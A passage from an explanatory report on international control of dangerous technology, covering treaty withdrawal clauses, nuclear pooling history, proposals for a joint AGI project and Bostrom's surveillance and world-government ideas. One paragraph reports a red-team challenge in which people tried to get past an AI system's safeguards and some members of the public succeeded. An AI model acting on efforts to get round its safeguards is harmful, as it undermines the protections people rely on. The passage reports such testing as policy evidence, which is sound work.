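2. Sovereignty: whether states can still change course.
3. Verifiability: whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
4. Precedent: whether earlier treaties have used something similar successfully.

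A treaty limiting AI development could set a fixed date for the limits to end. This has good precedents, but companies could spend the last months preparing to race. The limits could instead end after a period without AI accidents, which is fairly easy to check. However, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose, and a good record with today's systems would not show that stronger ones were safe. Governments could also keep the limits until they had set up a joint AI project, but if the treaty required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the limits in place by refusing.

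Progress in safety research would be the most accurate condition for ending an agreement, but experts could declare success too early. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to get past one AI system's safeguards and make it produce harmful answers. Nobody succeeded on all ten test questions, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

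He would therefore give a new organisation five years to propose conditions, with limits in force from the start. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. This leaves a loophole, because a state that wanted to resume development could reject every proposal, refuse an extension and wait for the treaty to expire.

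A member could also leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took that long, so a member could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that began building one. The notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if every country able to build frontier AI had joined.

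### Why easy exit attracts members and weakens the agreement

Suppose a state would gain 2 from a treaty in normal conditions but lose 10 if an outsider began to catch up, which it thinks has a one in four chance of happening. If the state cannot withdraw, the treaty is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 10, or −1, so it refuses to sign. If it could withdraw quickly enough to limit the loss to 2, the treaty would be worth +1 and it would join.

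But the same clause makes the other members' promises less valuable. If two powers each have a 10 per cent chance of leaving in any year, the chance that both are still members after five years is about 35 per cent. Each has a reason to keep chips, staff and plans ready in case the other leaves. These preparations would also make a secret breakout faster.

A longer notice period gives the remaining members more time to prepare. It can also encourage cheating, since a government that thinks it cannot safely wait two years may secretly break the treaty instead. Finke expects violations to become more likely if an agreement leaves states too little freedom. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, one country's notice released all the others at the same time. This reduced the advantage of leaving first but allowed Japan to end the limits for everyone.

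## Pooling: joint ownership and operation

A state that withdraws from an ordinary arms control treaty still owns its factories and employs its own experts, so it can start again at once. Pooling is meant to prevent this by leaving no state in sole control of the technology. Proposals differ in how much they pool:

- In joint research, members run a laboratory together and share what they learn. Each can still build what it likes at home.
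- In joint supply, members draw on a common stock or buy through a common agency, but they may keep plants of their own.
- In joint ownership with national use, members own a plant together and each takes home a share of the product.
- In an international monopoly, only the joint body may own or run the dangerous facilities.

Suppose three states each want enriched uranium for their power stations. If they share only a laboratory, they could still end up with three national enrichment plants. Joint ownership of a plant could reduce that to one, but the states could still build another unless the joint plant had a monopoly.

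### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

In January 1946 the US State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, then its second-ranking official, to study the control of atomic energy. The committee recruited five consultants, including Oppenheimer and David Lilienthal, who headed a government power company. Two months later, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an international monopoly. Historians call it the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

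The consultants had started by trying to design an inspection system. They gave up for these reasons:

1. Peaceful and military programmes use the same mines, plants and reactors for most of the way to a bomb.
2. If states may run these facilities for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to judge what each state intends to do with the product.
3. That takes a huge and intrusive staff. One enrichment plant alone might need 300 inspectors, and few good scientists would want a job that consisted of policing.
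4. States would still suspect each other of cheating, which would give each of them a reason to cheat.
5. If only an international body may run the facilities, any national mine or plant is itself a violation. Opening one is a "red light", whatever its owner says it is for.

The proposed Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every enrichment plant and plutonium reactor. It would also do all research on atomic explosives, so that its staff would recognise a new route to the bomb. States and companies could still use radioactive tracers, small research reactors and power reactors with "denatured" fuel, which the consultants thought nobody could easily turn into a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that the consultants were mistaken about this fuel. Diluting enriched uranium makes it unusable in a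 bomb until someone enriches it again, but no similar method works for plutonium.

Inspectors would still have to look for hidden mines and plants, but the consultants argued that the whole effort from mine to bomb would be too large to conceal. They were more worried that a country would seize the Authority's plants on its own soil, since international guards could do little to stop an army. They therefore proposed spreading the plants among several countries. If ten plants were divided equally among five countries, a country that seized the plants on its soil would gain only two, and the others could take over the remaining eight.

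This would prevent a lasting advantage but not a temporary one. In June 1946 the American negotiator Bernard Baruch estimated that a country might need several years to make a bomb from scratch, but only 12 months after seizing a plant, and less if it had prepared in secret. If the country that seized a plant took six months and the others took 12, it would have the only new bombs for half a year. Spreading the plants would also let countries that had none build a bomb much faster.

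### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

Baruch, a financier, presented the official American version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech. Andrei Gromyko answered with a Soviet plan five days later.

| Question | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous facilities? | The Authority, starting with the mines | The Authority, but private companies could mine and refine | Each state, under a ban on weapons |
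| When does the United States give up its bombs? | At a later stage, not specified | Once the controls are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who punishes a violator? | Other states, alone or together | The UN, with no veto | Each state's own courts; the veto stays |

Baruch insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to protect a violator with its veto. According to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*, many delegates privately called this "unrealistic". The Soviet Union expected the United States and its allies to dominate any UN body, and the veto was its only protection there. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless to both sides, because if a great power broke the agreement, the only serious sanction would be a threat of war, no matter how the Security Council voted.

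The order of steps mattered more. Baruch wanted the Authority to survey the world's uranium early on, while the United States would go on making bombs until the whole system was working. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union could bargain only with the secrecy of its research and its uranium, and that the United States was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to go ahead. The Soviet plan reversed the problem by requiring the United States to destroy its bombs before it could be confident that nobody else was making any. Small steps, which Jervis recommends in such cases, would have been hard to arrange because a state that reveals where its mines are cannot make them secret again, though it can rebuild a bomb it has destroyed.

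Many American officials also saw little reason to hurry because they expected the monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the necessary industry. The American arsenal grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test.

Stalin opposed admitting any foreign inspectors. They could have found targets for an attack on the Soviet bomb programme, and their presence might have weakened his regime. The Authority's monopoly was supposed to reduce the need for inspection, but its geologists would still have needed access to much of the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without seeming a mortal threat to the Soviet Union.

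On 31 December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, reports that the official Soviet objection was that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, so the abstention ended its chances, though delegates kept debating it into 1948.

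### Could any version have succeeded?

Some historians see a missed opportunity. Soon after Hiroshima, Acheson and the war secretary, Henry Stimson, wanted to negotiate joint control with the Soviet Union. In *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (1996), James Chace argues that their approach might well have produced an agreement to check the spread of nuclear weapons.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. They think success would have required a very different history, such as one in which Stalin died in 1945 or the two countries were equally strong. Soviet documents in Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* support them on Soviet motives. They indicate that Stalin followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was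 certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan. The evidence that a deal was out of reach is strongest for late 1946, when both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Nobody can test what an approach in September 1945 would have achieved, but Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb by then, and few American leaders would have given theirs up without inspections that he was unlikely to accept.

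### Five cases of partial pooling

*The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), an essay that applies this history to AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a powerful monopoly. Governments have partially pooled several technologies.

| Organisation | What members pooled | Who controls it | What members gained | Did national programmes stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
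| Euratom (1958) | Purchasing, safeguards and legal ownership of civilian nuclear material | European Community institutions | Secure supply, shared research | No; France tested a bomb in 1960 |
| Urenco (1970) | Uranium enrichment by centrifuge | Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany | Reactor fuel without relying on the United States | Separate centrifuge projects merged; British weapons work continued |
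| IAEA fuel bank (2017) | A reserve of reactor fuel | The IAEA | Insurance against a cut-off | No |
| CERN (1954) | Particle accelerators | Member states, one vote each | Experiments too expensive for one country | Some did |
| Intelsat (1964) | Communications satellites | Members, by investment | Global telephone and television links | No |

On paper, Euratom came closest to what the Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed. Its treaty makes the community the legal owner of enriched uranium and plutonium in civilian use, and gives a common agency the first right to buy them. But whoever holds the material may use it freely, and the treaty exempts material for military purposes. France could therefore join and build a bomb at the same time. Euratom's inspectors made it harder to divert civilian material, but the community's legal ownership mattered much less.

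Urenco pooled uranium enrichment, a more dangerous step, among Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. A joint committee of the three governments must agree on decisions such as exporting the technology, so no member can sell it alone. West Germany and the Netherlands gained a fuel industry. Neither had national control of an enrichment plant, which reassured neighbours who remembered the Second World War.

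The partnership also suffered one of the most damaging thefts in nuclear history. From 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor on the centrifuge project. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at the main Dutch site helping to translate secret German designs. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with drawings and lists of suppliers. Pakistan used the designs to enrich uranium for its bombs, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Sharing work among three countries and their contractors had given more people access to the secrets. Urenco's partners have since limited this risk by having a French plant run centrifuges of Urenco's design as "black boxes", which its operators can use but not open.

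The fuel bank, in eastern Kazakhstan, holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fuel one large reactor. The IAEA owns it, and donors provided about $150 million. A country can buy from it if its normal supply fails for political reasons and it has kept its safeguards agreement. It does not have to give up enrichment. The bank therefore helps a country that fears a cut-off, but gives a country that wants the option of a bomb no reason to stop enriching. Some countries also doubt such guarantees. Iran bought a stake of about 10 per cent in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, in the 1970s, but received no enriched uranium from it after the 1979 revolution.

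CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, has grown from 12 members to 25, which pay according to national income. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, so its members have few secrets to steal. Britain closed its largest national accelerator in 1978 to concentrate on CERN, while Germany kept its own laboratory. CERN is good evidence that states will pool an expensive project, but weak evidence that they would pool one that could decide a war.

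Intelsat had more commercial and strategic value. The American member, Comsat, began with 61 per cent of the shares and votes, but important decisions needed a vote at least 12.5 percentage points larger than the largest member's share. This meant the United States could block a decision but needed other members' votes to pass one. Other countries accepted this because only the United States could then launch the satellites they needed. The American share fell as more countries joined. Intelsat never had a complete monopoly, because the American military kept its own satellites and the Soviet Union founded a rival network in 1971.

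### Three models for a joint AI project

AI proposals usually aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, presents the proposal as tentative.

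Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a stricter monopoly in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban everyone else from developing it. The proposal is an outline and does not discuss whether governments would accept the ban.

Several plans, most of them European, have been called a "CERN for AI". In February 2025 the European Commission compared a €20 billion fund for large AI computing centres to a CERN for AI. That fund would share the cost of computing but would not restrict anyone else's research. The table shows what a project would look like under CERN's own rules.

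| Feature | MAGIC | CERN for AI | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | States that ban all other advanced AI development | Any group of states willing to pay | Nine founders: the United States, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others can join later |
| Voting | Left to negotiators | One vote per state | By share of equity, with 52 per cent for the United States |
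| Location | Left to negotiators | One main laboratory | Half the computing power in the United States, half in other founding countries |
| Security | Very strict | Low, because members publish their results | Encrypted models, with the parts split among founders, and kill switches |
| Benefits | Shared fairly among members | Open research | Profits for investors; 10 per cent of equity for countries that follow the rules |
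| Private companies | May build only narrow AI | Free to compete | Build the AI under contract and may buy shares without votes |

A laboratory that published everything could help safety researchers but would also speed up its rivals. If it kept its most dangerous results secret, it would have the same security problems as the other two models.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) prefers Intelsat because AGI, like satellites, would have mainly commercial uses. The 2026 proposal assumes the United States would not accept China as a founder, so it would invite China to join later. It leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

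### Where an AI monopoly loses the red light

The Acheson–Lilienthal argument works best if the forbidden facility has no legitimate use outside the monopoly. Enrichment plants met that condition in 1946, when nuclear power hardly existed, but large data centres do not, because the same chips run ordinary services for millions of customers. If a joint AI project owned every large data centre, inspectors could treat any other large data centre as a violation, but the project would control much of the world's computing.

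Forethought avoids this by leaving data centres in private hands. For work outside the project, countries would need permission only to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. But inspectors would then have to find out what other people's chips were computing, which is the problem the monopoly was meant to remove. Checking a training run by repeating parts of it would still require computers that all sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

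### Votes, shares and kill switches

In Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the eight other founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries that follow the rules on training and do not attack members. Later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing what values to train into it, would need a two-thirds majority.

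That check could fail if companies bought the whole 23 per cent, because their shares would carry no votes. Countries would hold the other 77 per cent, and the United States, with 52 per cent of all shares, would have 67.5 per cent of the votes, enough to pass major decisions by itself. Forethought's summary also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, but its draft treaty omits this requirement.

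Physical controls are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project. Six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt a model, and each founder could shut down the project's data centres with a kill switch. These controls would work only if engineers at an American site could not bypass them. The kill switches could also cause unwanted shutdowns. If each of nine governments had a 2 per cent chance each year of triggering its switch by mistake or losing it to hackers, the chance of an unwanted shutdown would be about 17 per cent a year.

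The countries in good standing would split half of their 10 per cent equally and the other half by population. Suppose the project made a profit of $1 trillion in a year and 190 countries qualified. A country of 10 million people would receive about $326 million, or $33 a person. A country of 1.4 billion would receive about $9 billion, or a little over $6 a person. All qualifying countries would also get access to the project's AI and a promise that members would not use it to violate their sovereignty. That promise would be worth more than the money, but countries without AGI would have no way to enforce it.

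### Safety against concentrated power

A joint project could make AI safer by ending the race among its members. Forethought also wants the project to fund training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that it gets far enough ahead to pause for months at dangerous moments. This would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts in return for more control. The plan fails if the project gains the lead but does not use it to slow down.

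If five competing developers each have a 3 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 14 per cent. A single careful project might have a 5 per cent chance. But if pooling also created a 10 per cent chance that one government or faction would seize control, the combined risk would be 14.5 per cent, and pooling would no longer reduce the risk. Nobody knows the real figures. Forethought counts concentrated power among its main doubts about joint projects, though it thinks a coalition of democracies would be safer than the United States acting alone.

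The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, illustrates two risks of pooling, theft and seizure. Britain paused its own programme and sent its scientists to join the American one. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed secrets to the Soviet Union. In 1946 Congress barred the sharing of nuclear secrets with other countries, including Britain. British leaders had no legal means of holding the United States to its wartime promises. Britain restarted its own programme and tested a bomb in 1952.

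A theft from an AI project could be even worse. Pakistan took years to turn Khan's designs into working plants, but a stolen model would be ready to run. Splitting an encrypted model among nine governments would protect it in storage, but the project's computers would have to decrypt it to run it, and spies would target those computers. A reader of Forethought's first report commented on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* that a multilateral project might be unable to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the project undesirable.

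### Why the leader might refuse

Suppose sole ownership of AGI is worth 100 to the United States, and it thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of building AGI first on its own. Going alone then has an expected value of 70. If a joint project has a 95 per cent chance of success and gives the United States 52 per cent of the value, joining has an expected value of only about 49. The United States would therefore refuse to join, just as many American officials in 1946 saw no reason to share a monopoly they expected to last.

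The other founders have some leverage, because the chip industry depends on supplies from the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If a threat by these countries to withhold them cut the American chance of success from 70 to 40 per cent, joining would become the better choice for the United States. Forethought suggests these countries agree on terms among themselves before approaching the United States. It admits that such threats seem unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close and could leave them powerless.

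The United States also has reasons to join. Partners would share the cost, supply talent and guarantee that the project received the best chips first, while the United States would keep control of most decisions. But the more control it keeps, the less the project reassures everyone else. China would see the project much as Soviet officials saw the Authority in 1946, because America would dominate it, China would be shut out at the start, and it would be designed to stay ahead. China would have a strong reason to continue its own programme, so the race between the two strongest AI powers could go on.

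## Preventive policing and world government

A joint AI project run by the United States and its allies could not make China stop its own programme. Even a project that every government joined would not stop a private person from making a weapon at home. Bostrom argues that general protection against dangerous inventions requires both preventive policing and strong global governance, two capacities that the semi-anarchic default condition lacks. The policing he describes must stop even people whom no punishment would deter, and the governance must work even when some states have good reasons to cheat or stay out.

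### Why the world would need both

Better policing would not prevent a "safe first strike" by a government, and might even make one more likely. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. A global authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, and could send inspectors to check. It could also keep an arsenal in case a state secretly rebuilt its own.

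"Worse global warming" also needs a global authority, to make every state adopt limits on emissions, but ordinary police could then enforce them.

Guarding against an engineered germ that could kill billions after a single release would require both capacities. If each of 195 states had a 0.1 per cent chance a year of failing to stop such a release, the chance of at least one failure would be 18 per cent a year. Every state would therefore need extremely good policing. Some might refuse to introduce it because they valued privacy, and somebody would have to make them comply. Bostrom compares a state that refuses, even if it is otherwise well governed, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

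### The High-tech Panopticon

In the eighteenth century, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed the panopticon, a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" would extend the idea to everyone. Each person would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to a central system. AI software would flag suspicious activity to a "freedom officer", who could question the wearer or send police or a drone. The software would blur intimate body parts and could hide faces until investigators need to see them. People could take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of how governments could misuse the system.

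Bostrom does not estimate what the system would cost, but he says that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. In 2019, when he wrote, $140 for each of 7.7 billion people came to about $1.1 trillion, which was about 0.8 per cent of world GDP after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries, but about 1.2 per cent at market exchange rates. He thinks savings on police, courts and prisons would probably exceed the cost.

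Whether $140 is realistic depends heavily on how often the software raises false alarms. Suppose it raises one per person each month, and an officer needs five minutes to check it. Watching 8 billion people would take about 4 million full-time officers. At $20,000 a year each, they would cost $10 a year per person watched. With one alarm a day, the system would need 122 million officers, at about $300 a year per person.

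The figure also leaves out the harm to people the police wrongly arrest, the harm to people who keep unpopular opinions to themselves because everything is recorded, and the cost of imposing the system on countries that reject it.

A government without such a system might jail people in advance. Bostrom considers a policy of locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. If everyone in jail had exactly that chance, 99 of every 100 would be harmless. He thinks the public would probably accept a similar ratio after losing a few cities.

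### Building the system before the danger appears

Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to build anything like this if they waited for a specific danger. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew that a nuclear war could destroy them, yet the world spent more than $10 trillion (in 2018 dollars) on nuclear arms and achieved only limited disarmament. A new biological danger could leave governments only days or hours to respond, for example if a blogger worked out how to turn a published laboratory result into a weapon.

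One option is to build the surveillance system early and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too useful to anyone who wanted to abuse it. Bostrom replies that a careful project in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one in a crisis. He admits that it might also inspire other governments to build copies without the safeguards.

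### Three forms of central authority

Global governance could take very different forms:

- A world state would make laws on many subjects and have more force than any country.
- A dominant power or coalition would leave other governments in place but could impose its will on them in an emergency.
- A single-purpose body would have authority over one technology, as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed for atomic energy, and leave everything else to states.

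Bostrom says that dominance by one superpower would in theory be enough to stabilise a vulnerable world. He does not claim that it would be legitimate or desirable. Most people would have no vote in the country that ruled them. The dominance would also have to be overwhelming. In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs and still could not make the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan.

Even a single-purpose body would have to overrule the United States, Russia and China about weapons they consider vital. If it had enough force to do that, it would be a very powerful organisation with a legally limited mandate. Otherwise, it would depend on the great powers' consent, as the UN Security Council does now.

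### The movement for world government after 1945

After Hiroshima, many prominent people concluded that only a government above states could prevent nuclear war. The publisher Emery Reves argued in *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945) that wars break out wherever sovereign groups interact without a common law above them. Feudal lords and cities had stopped fighting each other once they came under a stronger government, and he expected the same of nations. Albert Einstein supported the idea, and in 1949 more than 100 members of the US House of Representatives sponsored a resolution in favour of world federation.

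The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued in *The Illusion of World Government* (1949) that a constitution cannot create a community. People obey a government largely because they already feel they belong together, and Americans and Russians did not feel that way about each other. Civil wars support his point, since they break out under a common government.

The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed a more limited plan in *World Peace Through World Law* (1958). A reformed United Nations would have a permanent police force and the power to disarm every country, but national governments would keep control of most other matters. This partly addresses the fear of an all-powerful world state, but Clark and Sohn do not explain why the Soviet Union or the United States would disarm.

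### Deudney's theory of mutual restraint

The political scientist Daniel Deudney proposes an alternative to both anarchy and a single ruler, which he calls "negarchy", in which the members restrain one another and any common institutions they create. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argues that "insecurity results from the absence of restraint on violent power" (quoted in the reading notes *Deudney*, 2008). Nothing restrains states from attacking each other under anarchy, or a single ruler from attacking the people. In a review, Kupchan (2007) ranked the book among the most important recent works on international relations theory.

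Deudney's main historical example is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The federal government did not have a monopoly on legitimate force, because the states had their own militias. But the states were not fully independent either. They could not make treaties, for instance, or keep troops in peacetime without the consent of Congress.

This example shows that such a union can last more than 70 years. It is weaker evidence about rivals such as the United States and China, because the American states had just fought a war on the same side and had no powerful neighbour. The union also broke down over slavery, in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people.

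Countries could practice mutual restraint with nuclear weapons by storing warheads away from missiles and letting other countries monitor the stores. No leader could then launch a surprise attack within minutes, and no world ruler would control the weapons. That could be enough to prevent a "safe first strike". This arrangement would help against easy nukes only if the participating countries also policed their own citizens.

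### How a central authority could become the catastrophe

The main objection to a central authority runs as follows:

1. An authority able to stop any holder would need more force than any holder, and perhaps surveillance inside every country.
2. Ambitious people would try to take it over, and some might succeed.
3. No foreign army, rival system or place of refuge would then remain to end their rule or expose their mistakes.
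4. Creating the authority could require a war, because some great powers would refuse to submit.
5. The authority could therefore cause a disaster as bad as those it was supposed to prevent.

The economist Bryan Caplan has done most to develop the argument about tyranny. Totalitarian states try to control nearly every part of life. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises his finding that past totalitarian states ended through military defeat or because later leaders did not share the founders' commitment. Caplan explained on Econlib (2005) that a regime that wants to last must choose loyal successors, but while free countries exist, it must also expose those successors to foreign ideas or fall behind its rivals. A world government would not face this dilemma because it would have no rivals.

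North Korea fits the argument fairly well. Its ruling family has handed down power twice and kept most foreign influence out, but the country is far poorer than South Korea.

In a passage reproduced on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He admitted that this involved guesswork. If a world government did form, the chance of it becoming totalitarian could be much higher than 5 per cent.

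Even an authority with good intentions could make mistakes that nobody would be free to correct. In 1948 the Soviet Union suppressed genetics in favour of the false theories of Trofim Lysenko. Geneticists elsewhere carried on, so Soviet biologists could catch up after the policy ended in the 1960s. If a world government had imposed the same policy, nobody could legally have continued the research. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people under a world government could not escape bad policies by moving abroad, whereas roughly 3 million East Germans did so before the Berlin Wall went up.

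In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Tabarrok doubts that a world state would use its power well. Governments can already tax pollution within their own borders, yet many subsidise fossil fuels because the industry and its customers want them to. A world state could face the same pressures. It might also suppress harmless inventions, since a society that never changes is easier to control.

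Attempts to establish a world government could also lead to war. Shortly after the Second World War, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons. He wanted to prevent nuclear war, but the threat could have started one. A country moving toward world domination would also give its rivals a reason to attack before it succeeded.

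### Limited mandates and watching the watchers

80,000 Hours replies that a totalitarian regime would find it hard to become permanent, because it would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate foreign competition, internal resistance and social change. This is a good reason to think today's dictatorships will not last forever. It is less reassuring about a world government with universal surveillance, which would meet many of these conditions from the start.

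A narrower mandate would reduce the danger. Bostrom's argument supports giving a global authority only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation, not the power to set taxes or school curricula. But a camera that can detect bomb-making can also detect a political meeting, so a legal limit would not remove the ability to spy on dissidents.

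Technical limits could help prevent abuse. Under what Bostrom calls "structured transparency", several independent bodies must agree before the system can operate, and officials see only the information they need. Suppose any three of five bodies can unlock a recording, and each has a 5 per cent chance of falling under a would-be tyrant's control. If those chances are independent, the tyrant has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of controlling at least three. But if one party could win control of all five in a single election, the chance could be as high as 5 per cent.

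Ordinary citizens could also review the alarms. In one version Bostrom describes, the system sends an anonymous recording to 100 random people, and the authorities see it only if at least ten want an investigation. If each reviewer has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly suspecting an innocent person, the recording reaches the authorities about 3 per cent of the time. If prejudice against some group raises that chance to 10 per cent, the recording reaches them 55 per cent of the time.

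Nielsen calls for research into "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would protect liberty as well as prevent catastrophe. He sees plenty of room for improvement, because most existing surveillance has little outside oversight or competition, and agencies rarely split the work among groups with different motives. He adds that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet such companies seem to do much less harm. But Apple has no prisons, its customers can leave, and courts can punish it, while a world government might face none of these limits.

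The risk of tyranny worth accepting from a world authority depends on how much danger the authority would avert. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a devastating invention this century, and a world authority would prevent four-fifths of such disasters, lowering the risk of devastation by 8 percentage points. If lasting tyranny were as bad as devastation, the authority would be worth creating only if the chance of tyranny were below 8 per cent. If tyranny were four times as bad, because civilisation might recover from devastation, the limit would be 2 per cent.

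### Scarce inputs and monitored DNA suppliers

Preventing some dangers may not require a central authority. Controlling access to materials works well if a weapon requires something scarce, such as fissile material. Chip export controls rely on the same principle. This approach would not work against easy nukes, whose ingredients are widely available.

DNA synthesis, the making of genetic material to order, is a possible control point in biology. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should provide it as a service, so that people could not buy their own machines. The companies could check the customer and the requested sequence. Every company would have to do this, because an attacker could go to any that did not. They would also have to share records, or an attacker could order harmless-looking pieces from several companies and join them.

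Laboratories could also screen their staff, as American laboratories that handle dangerous germs already must. In 2019, Bostrom saw two gaps in the American rules. Attackers could look for a country with weaker ones, and the rules focused on samples even though information was becoming the greater danger. Screening could help for a few years while only specialists could use a new technique, but it would miss most potential users once other people could use it too.

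### Differential technological development

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. He would favour disease monitoring, better air filters and tools for finding secret weapons programmes. He argues that even a short delay can matter, in reply to scientists who sometimes say that if they don't invent something, somebody else will. If a new weapon carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each month until a defence arrives, the total risk over a 24-month gap is 21 per cent, falling to 11 per cent if the defence arrives a year earlier.

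Because of free-riding, companies have too little reason to supply this protection. Nielsen suggests taxes on technologies that endanger others, possibly including an "AI danger tax", though he notes that future harms would be harder to price than present ones.

Huemer (2020) makes the more basic objection that technologies powerful enough to do great good can usually also do great harm. For example, an AI system that can work out how to save lives can also work out how to kill people. This is a strong objection to sorting whole fields into safe and dangerous ones, but it applies less to specific products such as air filters, which have little use as weapons. Tabarrok adds that law-abiding companies would obey a ban on laser enrichment of uranium, while North Korea would probably ignore it.

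Bostrom thinks it may be prudent to start with partial measures like these, although they would cover only some dangers and might not work for long. The table shows where each measure could be enough by itself.

| Measure | Easy nukes, or an equally easy germ | Safe first strike | Worse global warming | Surprising strangelets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive policing | Yes, if every state does it well | No | Only if states first agree on limits | No, because the experiment is legal |
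| Strong global governance | Only if it makes states police their citizens | Yes | Usually | Only if somebody suspects the danger |
| Control of scarce inputs | Only while an essential input stays scarce | Only if the great powers accept it | Only if a few suppliers control the cause | Only if somebody suspects the danger |
| A few monitored DNA suppliers | Only for germs that require made-to-order DNA | No | No | No |
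| Faster defensive technology | Only if a cheap defence arrives in time | Yes, if it restores each side's ability to retaliate | Yes, if it provides a cheap clean substitute | Only if it reveals the danger beforehand |
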